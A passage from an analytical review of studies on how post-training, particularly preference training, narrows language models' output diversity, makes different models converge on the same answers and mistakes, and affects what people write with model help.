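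The low figures for programming may understate the loss of variety, because the embeddings can miss differences in how two programs work. The trained models' correct solutions also looked fairly uniform on a measure of program structure. This evidence is thin, though, because the paper compares the trained model's figure on one programming set with the base model's figure on the other.

Checkable tasks can show whether training removes errors, but not whether it merges good answers. In creative writing, which is closer to the cases that worry critics, the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 after training. Quality improved greatly, since a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the judge compared individual stories, and these comparisons don't show that the kinds of story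 that disappeared were the bad ones.

Another way to account for both quality and variety is to discard the poor answers and measure the variety among the rest. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) as finding that preference-trained models show more variety by this measure. This can happen even when training narrows the model's overall output. If a base model gives ten different answers and two are usable, a trained model that gives fewer different answers still offers more choice if four of them are usable.

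Lake and colleagues are therefore right that raw comparisons with base models exaggerate the harm. But their explanation doesn't account for the whole loss. Most of it remained among correct answers in mathematics and format-following, and merging can't explain repetitive stories or metaphors.

### How much comes from preference training?

Two papers from 2026 measured open models after every stage of training. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that the developers of many widely used models disclose little about how they trained them. The best evidence therefore comes from models of 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

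*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how varied OLMo 2 7B's answers were at four stages of training. A separate language model reads ten answers to the same prompt in sequence, and the set counts as varied if the last answer is still hard to predict from the earlier ones. The score also includes coherence, so a model can't score high by producing nonsense. On general instructions, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On prompts chosen to invite varied answers, the scores, in the same order, were 0.481, 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303.

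The table gives a p-value of 1.0 for the DPO step on general instructions, which would mean no evidence of a fall. This is probably an error, because the same result is described as significant in the text and the effect size is large for a sample of 150 prompts. A more serious problem is that the base model received the prompts as plain text while the later versions received them in a chat format, so some of the fall at the first step may come from the change in format.

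*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracked variety in the two Olmo 3 models, Think and Instruct, across 15 tasks, measuring it as the average embedding distance between 16 answers. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4 percentage points during DPO, then regained 4 points during reinforcement learning. Instruct lost 38 points during supervised fine-tuning, 23 during DPO and 5 during reinforcement learning.

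The paper describes Instruct as collapsing at DPO. Its sharpest drop did occur there, but the description could mislead because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned version of Think rather than from the base model. That version had only 38% of the base model's variety, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised this to 62%. Before DPO, Instruct was therefore already missing more of the base model's variety than DPO went on to remove.

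The rise from 38% to 62% also shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. Think had trained on answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. The breadth of the examples seems to matter at least as much as the training method, although retraining a model that has already narrowed may also have an effect.

Dividing each stage's loss by the total gives a rough share for each.

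| Model and prompts | Total loss | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, general instructions | 42% | 76% | 22% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B, prompts inviting variety | 37% | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | 66% | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 100% | 6% | −6% |

Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding. The totals for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are on different scales. The shares in the last column are small on average but vary widely between tasks. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct. A separate group of Olmo 3 models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93% of their variety on average. They also improved little on those mathematics problems, so they may have kept their variety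 partly because training changed them less.

DPO's share of the lost variety ranges from 6% in Think to 35% in Instruct. These shares depend on the order of the stages, and the same preference pairs might have removed much more from a model that was still varied. DPO removed 37% of the variety Instruct still had when DPO began, and 11% of Think's. Instruct's figure is within the 23% to 47% range that Sun and colleagues found for RLHF.

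That range gives a rough check on the table. If supervised fine-tuning leaves 62% of the original variety, as it did in Instruct, and RLHF removes 23% to 47% of what remains, then RLHF accounts for about 27% to 43% of the total loss. DPO's 35% share falls within that range. The calculation combines different models and tasks, but both papers measured distances between sentence embeddings.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that preference training directly causes about a third of the lost variety in a model like Instruct, and much less in a model like Think. Its indirect share could be larger because Instruct, like Tülu 3, learned partly from the answers of finished models, in its case GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. No published study has separately measured how much narrowing, if any, was inherited this way.

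## Do different models give the same answers?

Different models often give the same idea in different words when they answer an open-ended prompt. When they get a factual question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. The best-known measurements make the models' answers look more alike than they are, because the baseline is answers to unrelated prompts. No study has yet isolated how much of the similarity comes from preference training.

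### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real chatbot prompts with many reasonable answers. They chose 100 and had more than 70 models answer each one fifty times; their main figures show 25 of the models. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on which two models were compared. If these scores measure shared ideas, a user who tires of one model's suggestions gains little by switching to another.

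Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an answer's content reveals which model wrote it. For each prompt, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models and selected the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answer, they would all have come from one.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who re-examined the study in September 2026, calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. The study's figure of eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers with 50 answers each.

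### Equally good answers, unequal scores

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments to test whether automatic scorers recognize that several answers can be equally good. For 50 of the prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. In the other 12,500 judgments, people compared two answers. They often disagreed about which was better, and their votes on some pairs were split almost evenly among the options.

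Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each answer. All three kinds of scorer matched human ratings less well on answers of similar quality and on answers that people disagreed about. The researchers conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training then overvalues one of them. Under the formula for the trained model's optimum, even a small gap in score can have a large effect.

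Part of the drop is probably a statistical artefact. A correlation measures how well one set of scores tracks differences in another, and it falls when those differences are small. Selecting answers of similar quality makes them smaller. Suppose a scorer has a correlation of 0.6 with people across all answers. If the spread of human ratings halves and the scorer's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.35, although the scorer is no worse. The sets of disputed answers were also small, since the most disputed 2% of 750 answers is only 15.

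The study did not train any models with these reward models, so it doesn't show that their mistakes cause convergence. Two companies' models could converge in this way only if their reward models favoured the same answers.

### How similar are two different ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer's group points out that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. The table compares scores for such pairs with those Jiang and colleagues reported for min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety. Their scores with ordinary sampling were at least as high.

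| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, grouped by a language model | 54% | 20% |

The reported pairs pass the 0.8 threshold about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. So there is some real convergence or narrowing, but much less than a comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. Likewise, answers from two models with an average similarity of 0.71 are about as alike as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, while answers from two models at 0.82 probably share many ideas.

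The stricter standard may be slightly too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it from models' answers, so any style the models share when writing about the same topic makes different ideas look more alike. Style barely affected the scores for answers to unrelated prompts, where pairs from the same model scored 0.111 and pairs from different models scored 0.109. Whether style matters more for answers on the same topic is unknown.

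They also disputed the study's most famous example. According to the original version of October 2025, metaphors for time "form just two primary clusters", one around a river and the other around a weaver. In their own sample, Schaeffer and colleagues found only the dominant river cluster and a long tail of rarer comparisons. They then labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

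This correction makes the example more extreme, because answers agree more when nine in ten use the same metaphor than when they split into two clusters. Time is also an unusually favourable example, because individual models' answers varied least on it among the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, the month after the re-examination. In the main text, they now describe a concentration on the river and a secondary one on the weaver, and say that the answers to unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline. An appendix still mentions a "dichotomy" between river and weaver. The softer wording still fits the labels poorly, because the thief was more common than weaving.

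Measured convergence also depends on how the prompt is worded. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on fifteen models and twelve topics. In the most effective one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured the spread of the answers' embeddings by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers vary. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of all the models' pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. When they represented each model by its average answer, the effective rank rose only from 6.5 to 8.1, so most of the extra spread was within models, not between them.

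The evidence for new ideas was weaker. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. However, the share of answers the model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and some of those may have contained new ideas. Rewording is one of several possible remedies, and its effect on answer quality is untested.

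### What would people have written?

Comparing time to a river is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so models that choose this metaphor may be reproducing a human habit. We can't tell from either study, because neither has human answers to the same prompt. If most people would also choose a river, the models are like us in this respect, but if only one person in five would, the models' answers are much narrower than those of the people they learned from.

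The same gap affects the study's most striking cases, in which two models gave the same answer, character for character. People also give identical answers when a prompt has an obvious one. Many English speakers would complete "as busy as a" with "bee", but that doesn't show that they think alike in general.

Researchers have compared models with people on other tasks. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standardized creativity tests to people and to a broad set of language models. Such tests may ask for unusual uses of an everyday object. Answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people, even after the researchers controlled for how the answers were structured.

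This is the right kind of comparison for convergence, because it compares people with each other and models with each other. It is good evidence that models converge more than people do on such tests. It does not supply the missing figure for the Artificial Hivemind prompts, many of which ask for longer, more practical answers than a creativity test does.

### The same ideas in different words

Embedding similarity also misses much of what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 90 pairs of answers to Artificial Hivemind prompts. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but annotators rated it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

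Across all 90 pairs, the embedding score correlated with people's judgments of meaning at 0.42. Matching the two answers sentence by sentence did better, at 0.61. The embedding score had no significant relationship with people's judgments of form, which depended mostly on lists, headings and length.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, using 25 measures of content and form. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated how close the distance between models comes to the distance within a model:

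N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

Here D_between is the average distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, D_within is the average distance between one model's answers to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no closer than random answers. For embeddings, D_random is 0.895, D_between is 0.176 and D_within is 0.101, so N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91.

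N was 0.81 for sentence-by-sentence meaning but only 0.34 for overlapping phrases. It was lowest, at about 0.1, for the stock phrases models use to open and close their answers. A reader could therefore often recognize a model by how it begins and ends an answer, even when the content in between resembles every other model's.

The 0.91 for embeddings needs the same caution as the original study's figures, because it also relies on unrelated answers for scale. The distance between models was 74% greater than the distance within a model, but both are so small compared with the random distance that N is close to 1. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank the measures.

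They also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between different families' models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured sentence by sentence, so whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models' sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the trend has no single explanation.

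### Shared mistakes

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these problems, because two answers either match or they don't. Good models should agree on correct answers, so the useful figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated this rate from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
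|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, every pair of models agreed more often than random guessing would predict, and on Helm 97.5% of pairs did. Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture. On HuggingFace, each of these links added about 7 or 8 percentage points, so they explain only a small part of the agreement beyond chance. Models that differed in company and architecture but were average in other respects still gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong.

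More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. On Helm, this agreement was expected to be about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A second strong model may therefore be less useful as a check than you would expect from its accuracy.

In other tests too, models often chose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%, depending on the question. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although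 at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers. Test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and people fall for the same ones. An error in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that their measure ignores this. Without results from human test-takers, we can't attribute all of the excess agreement to something peculiar to language models.

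Shared errors can still have serious consequences. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by having 20 language models score real résumés for firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly assigned language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject.

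### Where could the agreement come from?

One likely cause is that companies train their base models on much of the same public web text, so the models can learn to give the same answers most often before anyone rates their output. Fortier and colleagues tested this with their "Happy to help" prompt on three base models and five topics. The table shows each model's most common comparison and its share of 100 completions.

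| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The three models' most common answers were the same for doubt, the same for language and closely related for hope. This is strong evidence that some convergence comes before preference training. But Llama's and OLMo's most common answers for time were different, and the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from OLMo's later versions all use the river. Training after the base stage may therefore have moved OLMo from one cliché to another, although the two sets of answers came from different prompts.

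It is also unclear how base models acquire their favourites. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the training text in detail, but their preliminary check found that a comparison's frequency in that text does not by itself predict whether a model will favour it. Recent web text contains answers written by chatbots, so a new base model may pick up habits from older models that had preference training.

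Developers also deliberately train models on other models' answers. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct both learned partly from OpenAI models, and models trained to imitate the same model could easily end up giving the same answers most often. Undisclosed training of this kind may explain some of the odder matches. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

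Fortier and colleagues tested how easily a model picks up an idea from example answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor for each topic. If that metaphor was already the model's most common one, it rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, but if it was the sixth most common, it reached only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, such as comparing time to a sandwich, had no effect for any of the five topics.

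They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing favourites but cannot introduce new ones. Their further test weakens that conclusion, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after five to seven copies of the example, less than 1% of the small training set. A teacher model that repeats a favourite phrase across thousands of answers could plausibly teach it to every model trained on those answers.

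Similar preference training is the third possible cause, and it could make models agree more often even if companies shared no raters or data. Suppose two models both compare time to a river with probability 0.5, a thief with 0.3 and a weaver with 0.2. The chance that they give the same answer is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. If raters' typicality bias cubes these probabilities, as in the earlier example, they become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 after rescaling, and the chance of agreement rises to 64%. Agreement rises because both models started with the same most likely comparison. If one had started with the thief as its most likely comparison, the same training could have made them agree less often.

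The closest thing to a direct test is Qiu and colleagues' comparison of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 after each stage of training. The two have different base models but went through similar sequences of later training. The average embedding distance between their answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, fell by about a third to 0.172 after DPO, and was 0.164 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The models also became more alike by measures of sentence matching and phrase overlap. However, some of their formatting habits diverged, including how they used headings and how they opened and closed answers.

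This result makes it likely that preference training can add to convergence, but it compares only two training sequences. The Allen Institute for AI developed both, so shared methods or overlapping data could account for some of the fall. Qiu and colleagues also did not treat the base models as directly comparable, because these needed worked examples in their prompts. So we can't tell from their figures how much of the total convergence happened before DPO.

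No published study isolates the effect of similar preference training on convergence. Jiang and colleagues state that they have not established the causes, and list tests on base models and on separate stages of training as future work. A suitable experiment would fine-tune several unrelated base models on the same human-written examples, then make two copies of each. One copy would be trained on preference pairs shared by all the models, and the other on pairs from a different group of raters for each model. If the copies converged only with the shared pairs, the common data would be responsible. If they converged equally in both cases, the cause would more likely be tastes that most raters share, or answers that all the models already tended to give before preference training.

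## Do trained models move toward an average or an ideal?

Whether trained models move toward an average or an ideal depends on the task. When a user asks a language model to predict a number from little information, the answer tends to be close to an average. In open-ended writing, models mostly repeat one answer. In a few tests, they gave answers that were neither average nor common, and some researchers think these answers were moving toward an ideal. Preference training can produce any of these results because it rewards what raters like, whether or not that is usual.

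### The charge of averageness

In her essay "Mean Images" (2023), which is mainly about image generators, the artist Hito Steyerl argues that the pictures they produce "converge around the average, the median", and compares them to Galton's composite photographs. She asked one generator, Stable Diffusion, for a picture of herself. She saw the unflattering result as how society sees her through a filter of "average internet garbage". Her title also plays on other senses of "mean", such as shabby, stingy and nasty.

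Others say much the same about text. The philosopher Armin Schulz, in *AI's growing threat to challenging ideas*, argues that language models reproduce the average output of human language users and therefore tend to be conventional. Rudko and Bashirpour Bonab make the same criticism in the title of a 2025 paper, *ChatGPT is incredible (at being average)*. The web designer Richard Rutter (2025), in *Another uncalled-for blog post about the ethics of using AI*, writes that people don't need to know the difference between a median and a mode to see that these models will "go with the average every time".

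Steyerl's essay suggests that the difference between an average and an ideal matters. She also says that generated images converge toward "extreme and unattainable outliers", such as anorexic bodies. An average of real bodies would not be anorexic. If she is right about both the averaging and the outliers, the generators are doing at least two different things.

### Mean, mode and preferred answer

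Suppose a survey asks people how many cups of coffee they drank yesterday, and 40% say none, 30% say two, 20% say three and 10% say five. The mean is 1.7 cups, which nobody drank. The median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order, is two. The mode, the most common answer, is none. If raters then judged an assistant's answers about how much coffee is sensible, they might prefer "one cup", which no one in the survey gave.

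The mean, median and mode are each the best single guess under a different scoring rule. The mean minimizes the average squared error, the median minimizes the average size of the error, and the mode is most often exactly right. Base models are trained to match the whole distribution rather than to make a single best guess. A perfectly trained base model, sampled at temperature 1, would answer "none" 40% of the time and "five" 10% of the time.

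Schulz's premise is therefore wrong about how base models learn, although it may still describe what users see. Lowering the temperature moves the output toward the mode, not the mean, and most text has no mean. For example, there is no midpoint between a river and a thief. A program can average their embeddings, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any sentence. Critics who call a model's prose average usually mean that it is typical or mediocre.

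### How training can abandon the usual answer

The two-answer formula that Slocum and colleagues derived can turn a rare answer into the standard one. Suppose the reference model gives an unusual answer 5% of the time and a common one 95% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the unusual one. At β = 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving the unusual answer are:

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/0.1) ≈ 0.0526 × 4,784 ≈ 252

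Odds of 252 to 1 equal a probability of 99.6%. At β = 1, the same preference would raise the answer's probability only from 5% to 11%. At β = 0.1, a majority of about 57% would be enough to make the two answers equally likely. Real models do not reach these figures, but the formula shows that a common answer can become rare despite the penalty for departing from the reference model.

Something similar may have happened to Llama 2. Lake and colleagues found that it presented both sides of controversial questions much more often after training. Its answers still became more uniform, so a model's output can narrow while moving away from the answer it used to give most often.

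### Predictions that shrink toward the mean

The claim that trained models move toward an average fits best when they predict facts about people. In *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, Xie and Xie (2025) asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey. When they supplied only age, race and gender, ChatGPT gave essentially the same figure to everyone who shared those characteristics, and its predictions varied much less than real incomes. The spread of predictions became more realistic when the researchers added each person's occupation and past income.

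A good statistical forecast does the same. If Y is income and X is what the forecaster knows, the variance of income has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first part is variation between groups of people who look alike to the forecaster, and the second is variation within those groups. A forecaster who always predicts the group's average captures only the first. Suppose half of a population works in a job that pays $30,000 on average, and the other half in one that pays $50,000 on average. Within each job, the standard deviation is $20,000. With incomes measured in thousands of dollars, the variance is 100 between jobs and 400 within them. The best possible predictions from occupation alone would have only a fifth of the variance of actual incomes.

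Predictions can vary less than people's real answers even without preference training. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with a random forest, an older statistical method, at predicting people's survey answers. The random forest's predictions had 72% of the variance of the real answers, and the language models' had between 67% and 85%. The paper also tested versions of two models whose safety training had been removed by developers. One model's percentage rose from 85% to 90%, and the other's fell from 67% to 45%.

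Xie and Xie extend the idea of regression toward the mean to writing. They had ChatGPT write abstracts for 2,000 scientific papers and found that the less information it received about each paper, the more alike the abstracts were. The abstracts could have moved toward an average, but they could equally have converged on one preferred way to write an abstract, and their similarity doesn't establish which happened.

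### The mode, but whose?

A model's most common answer is always the mode of its own distribution, so calling the metaphor of time as a river the mode explains little. Whether people also give it most often is a harder question, and the answer is still unknown.

Trained models sometimes have preferences that follow neither an average nor an ideal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that were all supposed to be equally likely, with none more usual or better than the others. More than 94% of the answers were the same option. In some cases the log-odds gap between options exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one.

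*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred whichever option was labelled C. The same models also had preferences that look more like values. In one test, they chose between a positive description and "10% failure rate", and all but one overwhelmingly chose the positive description.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the data they are supposed to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

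### Poems that rhyme too often

In *Cultural Collapse*, a companion to his article *Generative Aesthetics*, Ryan Heuser (2025) argues that language models idealize. He collected 15,018 poems from nine models and compared them with published verse by poets born between 1600 and 2000. A program counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed exactly.

| Poems | Share that rhyme |
|---|---|
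| Human, before the late nineteenth century | 84–91% |
| Human, late nineteenth century | 70% |
| Human, early twentieth century | 14% |
| Human, postwar | 4% |
| Models, no instruction about rhyme | 95% |
| Models, asked for unrhymed verse | 53% |

The models rhymed more than poets of any period, even though their training text comes mostly from recent decades. When Heuser asked for unrhymed verse, the share ranged from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro.

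The models' lead over the periods when poets rhymed most is small, and the program probably misses some older rhymes that no longer sound alike. The gap with postwar poetry is much larger. But neither result needs an ideal to explain it. Heuser cites an earlier study in which about 65% of human poems rhymed. Raising those odds to the fifth power, as strong sharpening might, would increase the share to 96%. A model could therefore rhyme more than poets ever did by exaggerating the most common form in a mixed collection.

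A second experiment tests this better. Heuser gave models the first five lines of a human poem to complete, and discarded completions that the models seemed to have memorized. For postwar poems, the base version of Llama 3.1 rhymed about 10% of the time and the instruction-tuned version about 60%. If tuning had exaggerated the usual form of a postwar poem, the tuned version would have rhymed almost never. Heuser suggests that training a model to be helpful pushes it toward forms that readers find conventional or pleasing.

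That is plausible, but the instruction-tuned model may instead have been less influenced by the opening lines and produced the kind of poem it writes most often. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and doesn't separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training.

Heuser looked for a simpler explanation in the training text and found that the poems in it were not unusually likely to rhyme. However, he searched for poems from literary collections, which would miss the large amount of amateur verse, song lyrics and greeting-card rhymes on the web. The usual poem in a model's web training text may well rhyme.

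### Invented authors and enthusiastic listeners

Heuser's other results are harder to explain by frequency. He told 12 models to play editors at the publisher Random House whose records had been lost, and to list the authors they had published in a given year, with each author's race. About half of the 43,876 authors they listed were white, compared with 90% to 95% in the real records for 1950 to 2000. The models would have listed far more white authors if they had matched those records, and almost only white authors if they had exaggerated the most common case.

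Heuser concludes that the models correct the past to suit present-day values. His figures on race are compatible with that, although the prompt's three categories, "White", "Black" and "Person of Color", may have encouraged an even split. His figures on gender fit less well. In most models' output, women were 90% to 100% of English-language fiction authors, compared with a historical share of 40% to 50%, and it is hard to say whose ideal that would be.

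*Tastes without distinction* (2026) found a similar departure when models answered an American survey on musical taste in place of people. OpenAI's model overstated the share of people who like folk music by 64 percentage points. Since no share can exceed 100%, at most 36% of real respondents can have liked folk. Most did not, so the simulated listeners had neither the average taste nor the most common one. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek overstated the popularity of 10, 13 and 14 of the 17 genres, respectively. Raters may have rewarded enthusiasm during training, but a comparison with survey data can't establish that.

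### A direct test for an ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tried to separate the average from the ideal. For each of 36 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day, they asked GPT-4 three separate questions, for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of the 36 cases, the first number lay on the ideal side of the average, which would be unlikely by chance.

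The individual answers make this much less convincing. GPT-4's spontaneous answers for how many calories a person eats in a day averaged 3.7. It had put the average at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, so 3.7 counted as a move toward the ideal. Most of its other spontaneous answers were also small numbers, many close to 3. The ideal was below the average in 30 of the 36 cases, so small numbers tended to fall on the ideal side. A program that answered "3" to every question would have fallen on that side in 26 cases, two more than GPT-4.

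A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, with a grade beside each. More hours earned better grades in one version and worse grades in another. GPT-4 estimated the average accurately in both, but the number it gave spontaneously shifted toward the hours with better grades. This is reasonable evidence that a stated value judgment can pull a model's answer away from the average. The prompt supplied that judgment, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that preference training gave GPT-4 ideals of its own.

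### Does a corpus normalize and a rating idealize?

In March 2026 Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar of digital culture, proposed that normalizing and idealizing happen at different stages of training. In her account, training on a corpus normalizes because the model learns what poems are usually like, while fine-tuning on ratings idealizes because it learns what people think a good poem should be like. Rettberg had previously called AI normalizing, with Davis's contrast between an ideal and a norm in mind, and at first she resisted Heuser's talk of idealization. She then noticed that her earlier argument concerned image recognition systems, which do not go through the same later training as chatbots.

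Rettberg remained unsure that "idealization" was the right word. She expected some normalization in the ratings as well, since developers probably disregard raters whose judgments are unusual. Raters are also often badly paid workers who want to finish a task, and readers of poetry may not share their idea of a good poem.

Her distinction is useful because the two stages learn from different evidence, the first from what people wrote and the second from which of several answers people liked. The gap between the two versions of Llama is roughly what she would predict. But her doubts are also justified, because nobody reaches an ideal in Davis's sense, whereas a trained model can repeatedly give its highest-scoring kind of answer. This is closer to Galton's scale, on which higher is simply better, than to the perfect woman of Zeuxis.

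### When frequency counts as quality

Raters tend to prefer familiar text, which is called typicality bias. Their ratings therefore partly measure how common an answer already was, which makes the two stages harder to separate. This suggests that preference training can turn a statistical norm into a prescriptive one, but that is an inference from the mechanism, and no experiment has tested it directly.

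If α, the strength of the bias, has the earlier invented value of 0.2, an answer ten times as common as an equally good one gets a reward that is higher by 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46. Without any bias, it would get the same advantage if 61% of raters thought it was better. The reward model outputs only a single score for each answer, so training favors the common answer equally in both cases.

Quetelet argued openly that the centre of a distribution was the true value. Raters may prefer familiar sentences without believing this, just because they are easier to read, and training then rewards those sentences as if they were better. A user can't tell whether the model gave an answer because it is usual or because it is good. Hacking found the same ambiguity in the word "normal".

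The bias also changes the rare-answer example. Suppose again that an answer starts at 5% and that 70% of raters would prefer it if they ignored familiarity. With α at 0.2, its rarity lowers its reward by 0.59 relative to the common answer, and only 56% of raters choose it. At β = 0.1, the trained model would then give it 41% of the time instead of 99.6%. For the two answers to become equally likely, 71% of raters would have to prefer the rare one on merit, compared with 57% if they had no bias.

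## Does the narrowing spread to what people write?

People who write with help from a preference-trained model tend to produce texts more alike than those of people who write alone. The effect is small on average. In an experiment that also included a base model, only the preference-trained model clearly made texts more alike. Most of the added similarity seems to come from text the model supplies, and there is much weaker evidence that people's own habits change.

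The distinction matters because normalizing power acts on people. A model that always compares time to a river affects nobody until someone reads or uses its answer.

### Essays with a base model, a trained model or no model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers through the freelance site Upwork. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. They wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with a version of InstructGPT. With either model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. The experiment produced 100 essays of each kind.

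The writers used the two models about equally. With both models, they accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the times they asked for suggestions, and the model supplied about a third of the text. Padmakumar and He then had another language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, about seven per essay. They scored each essay by how much the wording of its key points overlapped with that of the nine other essays on the same topic.

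| Measure | No model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

On the first two measures, the essays written with InstructGPT differed significantly from both other groups, while those written with GPT-3 did not differ clearly from those written alone. The differences are modest. Overlap between key points rose by about 8%, although the share of five-word phrases that repeated another rose from 0.9% to 2.3%. The GPT-3 figure falls between the other two in every row, so the study could have missed a small effect of the base model.

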